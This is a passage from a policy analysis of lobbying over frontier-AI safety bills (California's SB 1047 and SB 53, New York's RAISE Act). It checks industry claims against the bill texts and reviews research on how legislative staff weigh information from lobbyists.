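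The opposing endorsements did give Newsom accurate information about the politics of the bill. Signing it would mean going against Pelosi and eight other California Democrats.

### What Newsom adopted and left out

Newsom (2024) explained his veto in a message of about three pages. He used some of the opponents' arguments, rejected others and ignored most of their best-known predictions.

| Opponents' claim | Newsom's response |
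|---|---|
| A model's size is a poor guide to its danger | Adopted |
| The law should focus on risky uses | Adopted in part |
| The bill isn't based on adequate evidence | Adopted |
| The bill could hold back innovation | Adopted, as a possibility |
| There is no real danger to address | Rejected |
| States should leave the matter to the federal government | Rejected |
| Developers could go to jail | Not mentioned |
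| The shutdown rule would end open-source AI | Not mentioned |
| Start-ups would bear the burden | Not mentioned |
| Companies would leave California | Not mentioned |
| China would take the lead | Not mentioned |

Two days before the veto, Brookings had urged Newsom to judge the bill by its text and listed four subjects that opponents had misrepresented: how confident developers had to be that a model was safe, perjury, the kill switch and which developers the bill covered. Newsom repeated none of the misrepresentations. He also left out most of what CalChamber's coalition had told him on 6 September about "unrealistic guarantees" and "industry-killing" customer checks. His staff may have found these claims unpersuasive, or he may not have needed them.

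Newsom objected mainly to SB 1047's threshold. He presented regulating models by their cost and computing power as an alternative to evaluating their "actual risks regardless of these factors". The bill did both. It used cost and computing power to determine which developers had to assess their models, and whether those developers could lawfully release a model depended on the risk they found.

The governor made a stronger argument when he warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. He called adaptability critical without mentioning that the state agency could change the computing threshold. But the agency couldn't change the $100 million minimum, so the bill wouldn't have covered a dangerous new model that cost less. Covering more models would have addressed this but burdened the start-ups that other critics wanted to protect.

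Newsom also complained that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But a company that used a covered model to sort its email would have had no safety duties. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the bill mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. He understated the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but "basic functions" was still misleading. The same model can sort email and help someone plan an attack, so a developer can't assess its danger by looking only at its ordinary uses.

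### How much evidence would have been enough?

Newsom wrote that California shouldn't settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He didn't define the phrase, which presumably means a study of how quickly the systems are becoming more capable, and he cited no such study. His examples of work "rooted in science and fact" were state agencies' analyses of AI threats to critical infrastructure and guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was still developing. He also gave no source for his warning about small models, which was a prediction.

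Newsom also agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he didn't say what evidence, between a mere possibility and a proven disaster, would justify a new law. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) argued that opponents of regulation should state how severe, likely and imminent they expect the harms to be. Newsom stated none of these, so a legislator redrafting the bill would have had to guess what evidence he wanted.

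Lofgren praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) and repeated that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom had just written that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act. They agreed that there wasn't enough evidence to support SB 1047 but disagreed about whether California could regulate frontier models at all.

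### Lobbying and motives

Before the August letters, Newsom had publicly worried about regulating AI too heavily. In June, the conservative group ALEC Action (2024) cited his warnings in its campaign against SB 1047. The members of Congress therefore probably reinforced a view he already held.

The governor spoke on 17 September at Dreamforce, a conference run by the software company Salesforce. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg (2024), adding that he was weighing demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones. The law firm Covington & Burling quotes him as worrying about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", a concern he didn't repeat in the veto message.

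Lofgren's wording reached Newsom's message, directly or indirectly. She had told Wiener that she supported AI governance to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same seven words about federal work on AI. Whoever drafted the message may have read her letter or a text that quoted it, such as CalChamber's article of 9 August. But similar wording isn't always a sign of influence on the governor, because lobbyists also borrowed from him. An *Open Letter* requesting a veto opened with what Newsom had said "time and time again" about California's talent.

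Opponents lobbied Newsom. CalChamber's coalition copied its March letter to his legislative office, OpenAI copied him on its August letter, and several trade associations asked him for a veto. Lovely also reported, without naming the adviser, that Andreessen Horowitz had hired "one of Gavin Newsom's closest advisors" as a lobbyist. If so, the firm had access that few groups could match, but Lovely didn't report what the adviser said to Newsom or whether it affected his decision.

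Newsom also had personal ties to the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) noted that he spoke at Dreamforce with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce and the godfather of Newsom's oldest child. The friendship doesn't show that Benioff asked for a veto. But Newsom trusted Li, one of the bill's leading critics, enough to choose her to help lead an expert group. Fortune (2024) reported that choice along with the veto.

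People also questioned Pelosi's motives, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. In KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024), Pelosi denied that elections affected her position. Even if the rivalry influenced her, it wouldn't explain why Lofgren had opposed the bill nine days earlier.

Newsom's public statements are enough to explain why the economic arguments appealed to him. He had told the Dreamforce audience that he wanted to maintain California's dominance, and he began the case for his veto by counting the state's leading AI companies. He may have vetoed SB 1047 as a favour to technology companies, but that is an inference. He had signed more than a dozen AI bills in the previous month, and Wiener had told Lofgren that some of SB 1047's corporate opponents were also fighting other AI bills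 that session.

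## Were the same claims made against later bills, and did they work?

Opponents of later frontier bills repeated their forecasts that the bills would hurt start-ups and drive companies away, but mostly dropped the claims about jail and kill switches. They got much of what they wanted. Shortly before California's SB 53 passed in September 2025, legislators removed its requirement for outside audits and cut its maximum penalty by 90%. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on unsafe releases after the legislature passed it. In California, detailed objections to wording seem to have achieved more than the forecasts.

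The table compares what opponents said about SB 1047 with their main letters and campaign pages against the two later bills.

| Claim made in 2024 | Against SB 53 | Against the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail | Dropped | Dropped |
| A kill switch would end open-source AI | Dropped | Replaced by warnings about liability |
| Developers would answer for other people's misuse | Narrowed to models that others had modified | Repeated |
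| Start-ups would bear the burden | Repeated | Repeated |
| Companies or talent would leave the state | Repeated | Repeated |
| The bill would clash with other rules | Repeated | Repeated |

### A report that both sides could quote

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise California on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group released a draft in March 2025, took public comments and published its final report in June. Li had been one of SB 1047's best-known critics, which made the report hard for opponents to dismiss as the work of alarmists.

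The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would publish how they manage severe risks and outsiders would be able to check. It also favoured incident reports, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and thresholds that the state could update. It described the evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as "unclear but growing".

This didn't settle the main factual dispute of 2024, but the group's advice didn't depend on the answer. A state needs good reason to think a model is dangerous before it bans its release, but much less reason to make a company publish its test results, because those results would help show whether the model is dangerous.

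Wiener built SB 53 around the working group's report, which the governor had commissioned. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the new text for a hearing on 16 July and quoted the working group on every major duty. A year earlier, the same committee's staff had relied on an investment firm's blog post and a Twitter leak for technical figures.

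Staff sometimes took more from the report than it contained. The working group had praised third-party evaluation, in which outsiders test models for risks. Staff used this to justify annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether a company had followed its own safety plan. A company could pass such an audit even if its plan was bad. Staff also said the group believed audits "could have altered the trajectory of the climate crisis". In the passage they quoted, the group said only that outside assessment could have helped policymakers make "more thoughtful decisions".

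The group also doubted that computing power alone was a good way to decide which companies to regulate. Staff responded by adding a revenue threshold of $100 million, a figure Anthropic had recently used in its own proposal. But elsewhere in the report, the group had called thresholds based on the developer, rather than the model, "generally undesirable", and CalChamber's coalition quoted that passage in September.

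The report's most useful test for staff was "marginal risk", the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with, say, a search engine. Staff quoted the test and then asserted that frontier models meet it. Part of their evidence on biology was a classroom exercise at MIT. Within an hour, students using chatbots had identified four potential pandemic pathogens and obtained instructions for making them. As staff describe it, no group tried the task without chatbots, so the exercise can't show what the chatbots added. RAND's 2024 experiment had made that comparison and found no significant difference, but neither of the committee's two analyses cites it.

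In arguing for audits, staff also seem to have cited, as a model for California, a New York requirement that legislators there had already dropped. They called audits "arguably the most significant difference" between SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both houses of New York's legislature had approved in June. But the staff's footnote leads to an earlier version of the bill. According to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*, the act's sponsor said he had removed audits during drafting because the industry refused to accept them.

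### How SB 53 shrank

Wiener began SB 53 with whistleblower protection and CalCompute, two parts of SB 1047 that The Information called relatively uncontroversial. The Senate voted 37–0 for the bill on 28 May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Wiener added the main duties on developers in July, so the vote isn't evidence that senators unanimously supported those duties.

After the July amendments, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while CalChamber, CCIA, TechNet and the Insights Association opposed it unless amended. Their coalition letter was long and specific, and the September text included most of the drafting changes it requested.

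| What CalChamber's coalition asked for in July 2025 | The September text |
|---|---|
| Define a "frontier" model | Granted: a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP |
| Merge overlapping definitions of risk | Granted |
| Count harm from a single incident, not a "scheme, or course of conduct" | Granted |
| Exclude harm from publicly available information and federal operations | Largely granted |
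| Exclude blackmail and theft by deception | Refused |
| Require less detail in published safety plans | Granted |
| Limit the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Granted: the Department of Technology advises the Legislature instead |
| Accept existing model cards as transparency reports | Granted |
| Stop classing contractors as "employees" in the whistleblower rules | Granted, and contractors lost their protection altogether |
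| Allow 60 days to correct a violation | Refused |
| Judge the model's risk, not the developer's size | Refused |

The coalition had suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both employees and contractors. Legislators went further than the coalition had asked and protected only employees, so an outside expert whom a company hired to test its models had no protection under the bill.

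In its analysis of 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They had removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The coalition still called the penalties "steep", although $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the final revenue threshold of $500 million.

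Some objections to SB 53 misdescribed the bill. Chamber of Progress attacked its "arbitrary $100,000,000 compute cost threshold", but the bill had no such threshold. Committee staff printed the objection without correcting it. The Consumer Technology Association (2025) made a similar mistake in August, when it asked Newsom for a veto and objected to measuring computing "by cost". Both groups may have been thinking of SB 1047 or the RAISE Act, which did use cost.

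CTA also predicted that audits would "drive innovation out of California". Legislators removed the audits within weeks, so nobody can test that forecast. CTA warned Newsom that signing any of the five AI bills it opposed would probably lower California's place in CTA's own ranking of innovation-friendly states.

The coalition's best remaining argument, which the working group supported, was that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with powerful models. But at the same time, Chamber of Progress was complaining about the burden on start-ups. Legislators sided with the start-ups and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

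SB 53's narrower duties explain much of why opposition was milder. The bill did not require sworn certificates or a shutdown capability, which left no basis for the claims about jail and kill switches. Under the July amendments, developers only had to disclose whether they could shut down models they controlled. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Anthropic also wrote that it already followed such practices, so the law would require little new work from it and would stop its competitors from doing less.

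The working group probably also influenced Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 at the end of September. He had vetoed SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, so a second veto would have been awkward to explain when SB 53 came from his own experts' recommendations, as Encode (2025) and its allies reminded him earlier that month.

### The RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act offers a rough comparison, because several of the same groups fought it in the same year and it was much closer to SB 1047. Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. The version the legislature passed covered companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for training. It barred a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is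 entering its final stretch*. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

With a release ban in the bill, opponents went back to arguing about misuse and open source. In May 2025, eight organisations and one researcher sent legislative leaders a letter, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. Five of the organisations had also fought SB 1047. The signatories said the bill held developers responsible for misuse by strangers, and compared this to blaming a carmaker for every accident. But a stranger's misuse was not in itself a failure to comply with the bill, and Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* describes penalties that the state attorney general could seek from companies that failed to comply.

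The letter also made a better argument about the bill's exemption for Empire AI, a computing project for the state's universities. The signatories asked why any model should be exempt if models were inherently dangerous. Training a dangerous model at a university doesn't make it safer. Few university models would have been large enough to matter, but that also means the exemption was hardly necessary.

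Andreessen Horowitz backed the American Innovators Network (AIN), a new coalition of start-ups and venture-capital firms. In June, AIN sent legislators a memo against the RAISE Act and other AI bills. City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reported that the memo warned of legal trouble for teachers and for people who help victims of domestic violence. Neither the teachers nor the helpers train models at a cost of $100 million. AIN may have meant one of the other bills, but a busy reader could easily have applied the warning to RAISE.

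The American Innovators Network's *Protect New York's Tech Economy* made the strongest version of the start-up claim, that "every startup will eventually be covered". The group reasoned that the $100 million threshold counted a company's training costs over its whole life. That was a fair warning for a well-funded laboratory that trains several large models, but a start-up spending $1 million a year on training would take 100 years to reach the threshold.

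AIN added that the act applied to distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, costing only $5 million. According to Transformer, the act would have covered only companies that had spent over $100 million in total. A small company with one $5 million model would therefore have had no duties under it.

Others concentrated on open-source AI. A letter from investors in Empire Report New York's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* warned of a "crushing burden" that would fall even on individual developers, though they were far below the threshold. The AI Alliance (2025), which represents open-source developers, wrote to legislative leaders on 10 June. It objected to making developers liable for uses they couldn't control, and its campaign page suggested that companies might move research out of New York. The worry about liability was reasonable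 for a large company releasing an open model, as it had been under SB 1047. The prediction about research was weaker, because R Street Institute's coalition complained that the bill applied to developers wherever they were, and if so, leaving the state would not have exempted them.

### How supporters answered

When City & State asked Bores, a sponsor of the bill, about AIN's memo, he criticised Andreessen Horowitz for a controversial hire and didn't discuss the bill's text. Gounardes, also a sponsor, said that AI executives wouldn't drive their children at 150 miles an hour without seat belts.

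Bores was more convincing about the process. Chamber of Progress had called the bill "rushed", but Bores said he had given the most affected companies a draft a year before Hochul took up the bill, and a second draft that December. Some of them engaged in detail. He said venture-capital groups in California chose not to, and then spent heavily against the bill.

Encode published a point-by-point rebuttal. It responded to the claim that developers would leave by saying that opponents had predicted the same exodus over three other New York bills and that it "has not happened". This evidence was weaker than it appeared because one of the three, the Health Information Privacy Act, never took effect after Governor Kathy Hochul later vetoed it. Encode's argument about the size of New York's market and its supply of skilled workers was stronger.

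Encode also warned that waiting a year might be too late, because some experts thought AI could start causing severe harm in 2025. No disaster on the scale the bill addressed happened that year. That doesn't disprove the warning, which was only about what could happen, but supporters were again using an untestable forecast to create urgency.

New York's committees don't usually publish analyses like California's, so it is harder to see how legislative staff there weighed these arguments. Much of the public case for the bill came from its sponsors. Their press release, published by the New York State Senate, cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

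The bill's critics included people who were not lobbying for investors. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear and saw "a real risk to smaller companies". His concern deserved attention because Anthropic later supported SB 53.

### What changed after the vote

The campaign failed to stop New York's legislature from passing the bill with the release ban intact. AIN then turned to the public and the governor. State records reviewed by Transformer show lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025. AIN also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads opposing the act and at least $57,000 on Facebook ads. The Google ads appeared more than six million times. Some of the ads came with a form letter to Hochul.

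In New York, a governor can negotiate changes to a bill that has already passed. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul persuaded the sponsors to give up the release ban, the broader incident reports and the higher fines. The final act copies much of SB 53's wording and applies its strictest duties to the same companies as SB 53, which are those with models above 10^26 FLOP and revenue above $500 million. Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

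Hochul gave no public reason for the changes. Phillips-Robins and Singer think that SB 53's approach probably seemed less likely to provoke the industry. If so, lobbying worked, though more through the threat of future trouble than through evidence about the bill. But Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier, so Hochul could also borrow a text that another large state had accepted. Consistency between the two states was a good reason to use it, whether or not the claims about start-ups were true.

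SB 1047 followed a similar path. In both states, legislators kept the bill's strictest duty, and the governor then removed it at a stage with no hearing or staff analysis.

Industry groups disagreed about what they had gained from the amendments to the RAISE Act. Tech:NYC (2025), which had said in June that the act and other bills would squander the state's lead in AI, welcomed the final version as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". In the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, the director of American Innovators Network thanked Hochul for the amendments but complained of a growing patchwork "for small developers to navigate", although the act's strictest duties don't apply to small developers.

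### Election spending and the large developers

While the act awaited Hochul's signature, AI investors also targeted Bores, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. On 17 November 2025, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the act, reported that he would be the first target of Leading the Future, a super PAC with over $100 million. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not give money to candidates. The Tech Oversight Project named Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI among the super PAC's personal backers. Anthropic funded the other side, announcing in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that favours AI safeguards.

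Leading the Future's decision came five months after New York's legislature voted, so it couldn't have affected the act's passage. It was more useful as a warning to other legislators. Staff can check a false claim against the text of a bill, but that doesn't protect the legislator they work for from millions of dollars in hostile advertising. The result of a single race wouldn't show how voters felt about frontier AI, since people choose a member of Congress for many reasons.

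Bores also accused Andreessen Horowitz of phoning New York's members of Congress to get them to criticise his bill, according to Transformer. Lovely had reported similar lobbying against SB 1047. Bores's account is a sponsor's allegation about an opponent, but if it's right, the firm was again trying to get more trusted people to make its case.

The large developers were less hostile than the investors. Bores said he had consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while redrafting the bill, and OpenAI wrote to Newsom in favour of harmonised regulation. Anthropic told California legislators that it would prefer a federal law but that AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Phillips-Robins and Singer doubted that many companies would lobby hard to abolish disclosure rules like these. The companies had good reason to accept the rules, because many already published safety plans and the stricter duties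 had been dropped.

### Do state laws form a patchwork?

Opponents of state regulation often say that developers face a patchwork of about 1,000 AI bills. Totals like this, such as MultiState's for 2024, include proposals on every AI subject, and most bills never become law.

Far fewer laws apply specifically to frontier developers. In February 2026, Phillips-Robins and Singer counted two, in California and New York, with similar bills pending in Michigan and Utah. The two laws share their main definitions and disclosure duties, so a company could probably write one safety plan for both. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own frontier rules. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded that the feared extra burden had not appeared. Singer was a lead author of the report behind SB 53, so he had some interest in seeing its approach spread, but anyone can check the overlap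 by comparing the two laws.

The laws could still diverge. New York created an office that can add disclosure rules by regulation, a power no agency has under SB 53. Illinois made a larger change in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits of a kind that California and New York had dropped. A company operating in all three states now has to arrange audits because of Illinois alone, so the extra cost is real but comes from one identifiable rule rather than 1,000 bills.

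The patchwork argument is stronger against laws on how businesses use AI, because these can affect any employer or hospital. In its August letter, CTA cited a CalChamber estimate that a bill on automated workplace decisions could cost California businesses up to $1 billion. This creates a problem for opponents who say states should regulate uses instead of models. In its memo, AIN supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" while opposing a New York bill on the ethical use of AI.

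Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, but two attempts to block state AI regulation failed in 2025. In July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove one of them from a budget bill. In December, President Trump issued an executive order that promised draft legislation and told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the authority to override state AI laws. They also report that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a "burdensome" law, but that the published version did not.

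Both state laws already offer a way to avoid duplicate paperwork. If the federal government adopts an equivalent standard, California and New York can let companies comply with their disclosure rules by meeting that standard.

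## What does research show about how legislative staff treat unchecked claims?

Research on lobbying suggests that legislators get much of their outside help from groups they already agree with, which gives them little reason to check it. Experiments show that outside information can change what legislators do. But these studies mostly measure attention, support for bills or beliefs about public opinion, and they don't show whether staff can tell sound claims from unsound ones.

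### Lobbyists as extra staff

Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, ask why lobbyists spend so much time with members of Congress who already support them, which would make little sense if lobbying worked mainly by changing minds. They argue that legislators have too little time to work on everything they care about. A lobbyist who specialises in one issue can supply research, speeches, draft amendments and news of how colleagues will vote, so the legislator does more on that issue without having changed their mind.

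Hall and Deardorff's model treats an office's effort as a budget, which lobbyists enlarge. For example, an office might have 40 staff hours a week and spend 10 of them on AI. If a lobbyist offers another 10 hours' worth of work on AI and the office keeps the same balance between issues, AI gets 12.5 hours and everything else gets 37.5, because staff spend most of the time they save on other work. If the lobbyist instead matches the office's own effort hour for hour, and staff keep spending 10 hours on AI, AI gets 20 hours and other issues still get 30. Hall and Deardorff think matching is closer to real lobbying, since an idea for an amendment achieves nothing unless somebody in the office works on it.

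The model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, especially powerful ones such as committee leaders, while ignoring opponents and seldom approaching the undecided. It also predicts that groups with no money to give will still get meetings, because their research is useful.

One of two older accounts of lobbying treats it as an exchange of campaign contributions for votes. Hall and Deardorff object that neither side could enforce such a bargain and that the sums are too small. The median contribution from a political action committee was well under $1,000, and one study they cite found that farm groups gave only $180 more during the debate on a 1985 farm bill.

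The other account is persuasion, in which lobbyists use information that legislators lack to change their minds. This gives lobbyists a reason to mislead, though a weaker one when the legislator is already an ally. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try persuasion when a legislator has no strong view, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt.

### Which account fits SB 1047?

The subsidy account fits the bill's supporters best. The sponsors shared Wiener's aim and gave him technical help, so they had little reason to mislead him, but they and Wiener could still make the same mistake. Encode Justice assured staff that the bill would spare smaller start-ups before the text contained any cost threshold, and Wiener, as the bill's author, was less likely than others to object.

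The opponents' letters fit the model less well. Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener, whom the model predicts it would ignore, although its letter was public and probably meant for other readers too. CalChamber's coalition wrote to a committee consultant, who has no obvious place in the model. Unlike legislators, who choose which issues to work on, consultants must analyse every bill they are assigned, so a letter that quotes the current text and gives section numbers saves them time whether or not they agree with it. Lobbyists can therefore subsidise the work of people who aren't their allies, and some of the lobbyists' conclusions may end up in the analysis.

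Persuasion best describes the last stage. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, so the result there was hardly in doubt, but Newsom's decision was uncertain. Hall and Deardorff wrote about legislators, but an undecided governor is an even better target for persuasion because he can stop a bill alone. They also describe indirect lobbying, in which a group gives material to sympathetic politicians who then persuade undecided colleagues. The letters from members of Congress may have worked this way, though the public record doesn't show what lobbyists gave those members.

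The exchange account is the hardest to test. A researcher would need to compare the timing of contributions with legislators' decisions on the bill, and still rule out that donors were rewarding legislators who already agreed with them. The objection about small sums also doesn't apply to Leading the Future, the super PAC that later targeted Alex Bores, and super PACs didn't exist in 2006. A threat to spend millions against a legislator doesn't need an enforceable bargain either, because other legislators can see what happened to the first target.

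### Studies of congressional staff

*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports an August 2016 survey of chiefs of staff and legislative directors, the senior aides who advise members of Congress on policy. It drew 101 responses, a rate of 9.6 percent. The researchers asked the aides to estimate how many of their constituents supported five policies, such as background checks on gun sales, and compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys.

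The aides' estimates of support for policies were often badly wrong. For example, 91 percent of them underestimated support for background checks. Aides who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and liberal membership groups made larger errors. Estimates also varied with the aides' own opinions. On each policy, the average estimates of aides who agreed with it and aides who disagreed differed by 17 to 36 percentage points. Aides who had served longer in Congress were no more accurate.

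These are correlations, so they can't show that lobbyists caused the errors. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues therefore added two experiments.

The first used a method for asking embarrassing questions. Half the aides saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a representative of a business, and said how many of them had given them "a new perspective" on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list plus a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. No aide had to say which items they had counted. The average was 2.84 for the shorter list and 3.30 for the longer one, and the difference suggests that about 45 percent of aides had gained a new perspective from a contributor.

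That figure is very uncertain because its standard error is 27 percentage points, which makes the data compatible with anything from zero to nearly all aides. The question was also about a conversation with a contributor, not the contribution itself, so an aide could have learned something useful from a group that happened to be a donor. The article's introduction describes the result as aides changing their opinion about legislation after a contribution, which is stronger than what the aides reported.

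In the second experiment, aides imagined receiving letters about a bill from employees of a large local company, members of a non-profit citizens' group or ordinary constituents. Of the aides asked about the employees' letters, 62 percent thought they were at least somewhat representative of local opinion, compared with 34 percent for ordinary constituents and 29 percent for the citizens' group. Each group of aides had only 17 to 36 people, and the researchers hadn't registered their hypotheses in advance, so the exact gap needs confirming.

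This result is relevant to Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047. About 140 start-ups signed it, and an aide might have taken that as a sign of wider local opinion. But the experiment didn't test whether aides would also have believed what the letter said about jail, and someone who misjudges how many voters support a bill can still read the bill correctly.

### Studies of state legislators

Briefings can change what state legislators do. In a Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment in a southern state that randomly assigned legislators to receive briefings on real bills. The briefings made legislators more likely to cosponsor the bills, and the effect spread to colleagues who shared their offices. This resembles the chain of endorsements against SB 1047, in which politicians cited other politicians. Relying on a colleague is a sensible way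 to save time if the first person has checked the claim, but it spreads mistakes just as easily.

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran the most relevant experiment on AI, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others described the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on links and who registered for or attended a webinar.

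Compared with the plain description, expert information increased this engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent. The researchers found the two equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain email, 64 would have responded to the expert version and 67 to the story. It also made no difference whether an email presented AI as an ethical issue or as a matter of technological competition.

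Clicking on a link doesn't show that the reader believed the content, and the offices heard from only one organisation. Still, the result helps explain why both sides of the SB 1047 debate relied on vivid cases. A story about an attack on a wastewater plant or a founder in jail can attract as much interest as a technical report, and is much quicker to write.

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) includes a follow-up survey of legislators' own views from late 2021 and early 2022. Of the respondents, 65 percent thought it was better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal government rules to looser oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Only 129 legislators took part, about 2 percent of those invited, and they may have been unusually interested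 in AI policy.

The survey also asked whom legislators should listen to about AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. The parties ranked academics similarly on specific questions about ethics or about security and competitiveness.

Jacobson and colleagues compare two Colorado bills and suggest that academic witnesses can help a bill win support from both parties. No academics testified on a 2021 bill about insurers' use of AI, and it passed on a party-line vote. Six academics supported a 2022 bill on facial recognition, and it attracted more Republican votes. The bills also affected different industries and raised different issues, so the comparison can't isolate the academics' influence. Trusting academics would have done little to settle the debate over SB 1047, since Li opposed the bill while Hinton and Bengio supported it.

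### What applies to California's consultants?

Committee consultants are as short of time as congressional aides. An attorney with about 130 bills to handle over two years has good reason to welcome a well-organised letter. The findings about constituents apply less well to consultants, because a member's chief of staff has to think about voters, while a committee consultant writes for a whole committee and mostly explains what a bill would do. Letters from local employees would probably matter more in members' own offices just before a floor vote.

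Consultants are also specialists, at least compared with an aide who covers every issue. Someone who has analysed privacy bills for years should be good at spotting a misread definition. The finding that experience didn't help congressional aides doesn't contradict this, because it concerned their guesses about public opinion. Aides rarely learn how wrong those guesses were, whereas a consultant can immediately check a letter against the bill. However, expertise in privacy law doesn't help a consultant judge how much fine-tuning makes a language model dangerous.

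Publishing bill analyses is another safeguard, because a lobbyist who finds a mistake in a California analysis can point it out at the hearing, whereas private advice in a congressional office can stay wrong for years. This works only if people have time to read the analysis, and for SB 1047 they had a few days at most.

Schiff and Schiff's result for professional legislatures is harder to apply to California. In their experiment, offices in more professional legislatures, meaning those with more staff and longer sessions, engaged more with both stories and expert information. California's legislature is among the most professional in the country. But offices in states with less experience of AI policy also engaged more, and California had more experience than most.

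None of these studies gave staff two conflicting claims about a frontier AI bill and varied whether anyone had checked them. *More than Mere Access* (Furnas, LaPira and colleagues, 2023) used a design that could be adapted to do this. It presented 436 congressional staffers with an imaginary request and varied who made it, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. A researcher could give consultants a real section of a bill with two opposing letters, one of them wrong, and tell half the consultants that an independent expert had reviewed the letters. The researcher would then measure how often the consultants identified the error and how long it took.

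### Ways to check a claim before the vote

California has institutions that could have checked some of the claims about SB 1047. The Office of Legislative Counsel drafts bills and gives legislators legal opinions. The California Council on Science and Technology, a non-profit, connects state officials with scientists and places some scientists in legislative offices as fellows.

| Method | What it could have tested | What it would have left open |
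|---|---|---|
| Opinion from Legislative Counsel | Whether an honest mistake could be perjury; whether the July shutdown rule covered downloaded copies | How prosecutors and courts would behave |
| Briefing from the science council | Whether a developer could rule out dangerous abilities before training | How likely a catastrophe was |
| Commissioned report | The cost of tests, audits and security | Whether companies would leave |
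| Disclosure of sources and funding | Who paid for a claim; how a poll worded its questions | Whether the claim was true |
| Written predictions with dates | Forecasts about relocation, prices and AI's abilities | Almost everything until after the vote |

**Legal opinions** would have been the easiest to fit into the timetable, because answering the perjury question required only the bill and the existing statute. Wiener could also have learned from an opinion in July that his shutdown rule had two plausible readings, before Li published one of them as fact. The legislator who requested an opinion could keep it private, so its effect on the public debate would have depended on that legislator.

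A consultant can often find out that a technical claim is disputed by spending an afternoon with three researchers, without a full study. The researchers might have disagreed about whether a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, but staff could then have told members what the disagreement was about. The council would also have had to ask about financial interests, since Li and Hendrycks both had ties to AI companies.

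If the Legislature had commissioned a cost study in September 2023, when Wiener published an outline of his bill, it could have had an answer before the Assembly voted. The final votes were almost a year away. The researchers could have asked several testing companies, auditors and security firms for prices, so members would not have had to rely on one witness's estimate of testing costs. A committee with nine days to analyse a new text could not have waited for a report like the one from Newsom's working group, which took about nine months from the veto to finish.

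A committee could require anyone making a factual claim about a bill to name the version, the section and any source. That would have caught several complaints about wording that had already changed. If pollsters had been required to supply their full questions, those questions would have explained most of the gap between 65 and 28 percent support for SB 1047. Staff could also use funding disclosures to decide which claims to check first, though funding doesn't show whether an expert is right.

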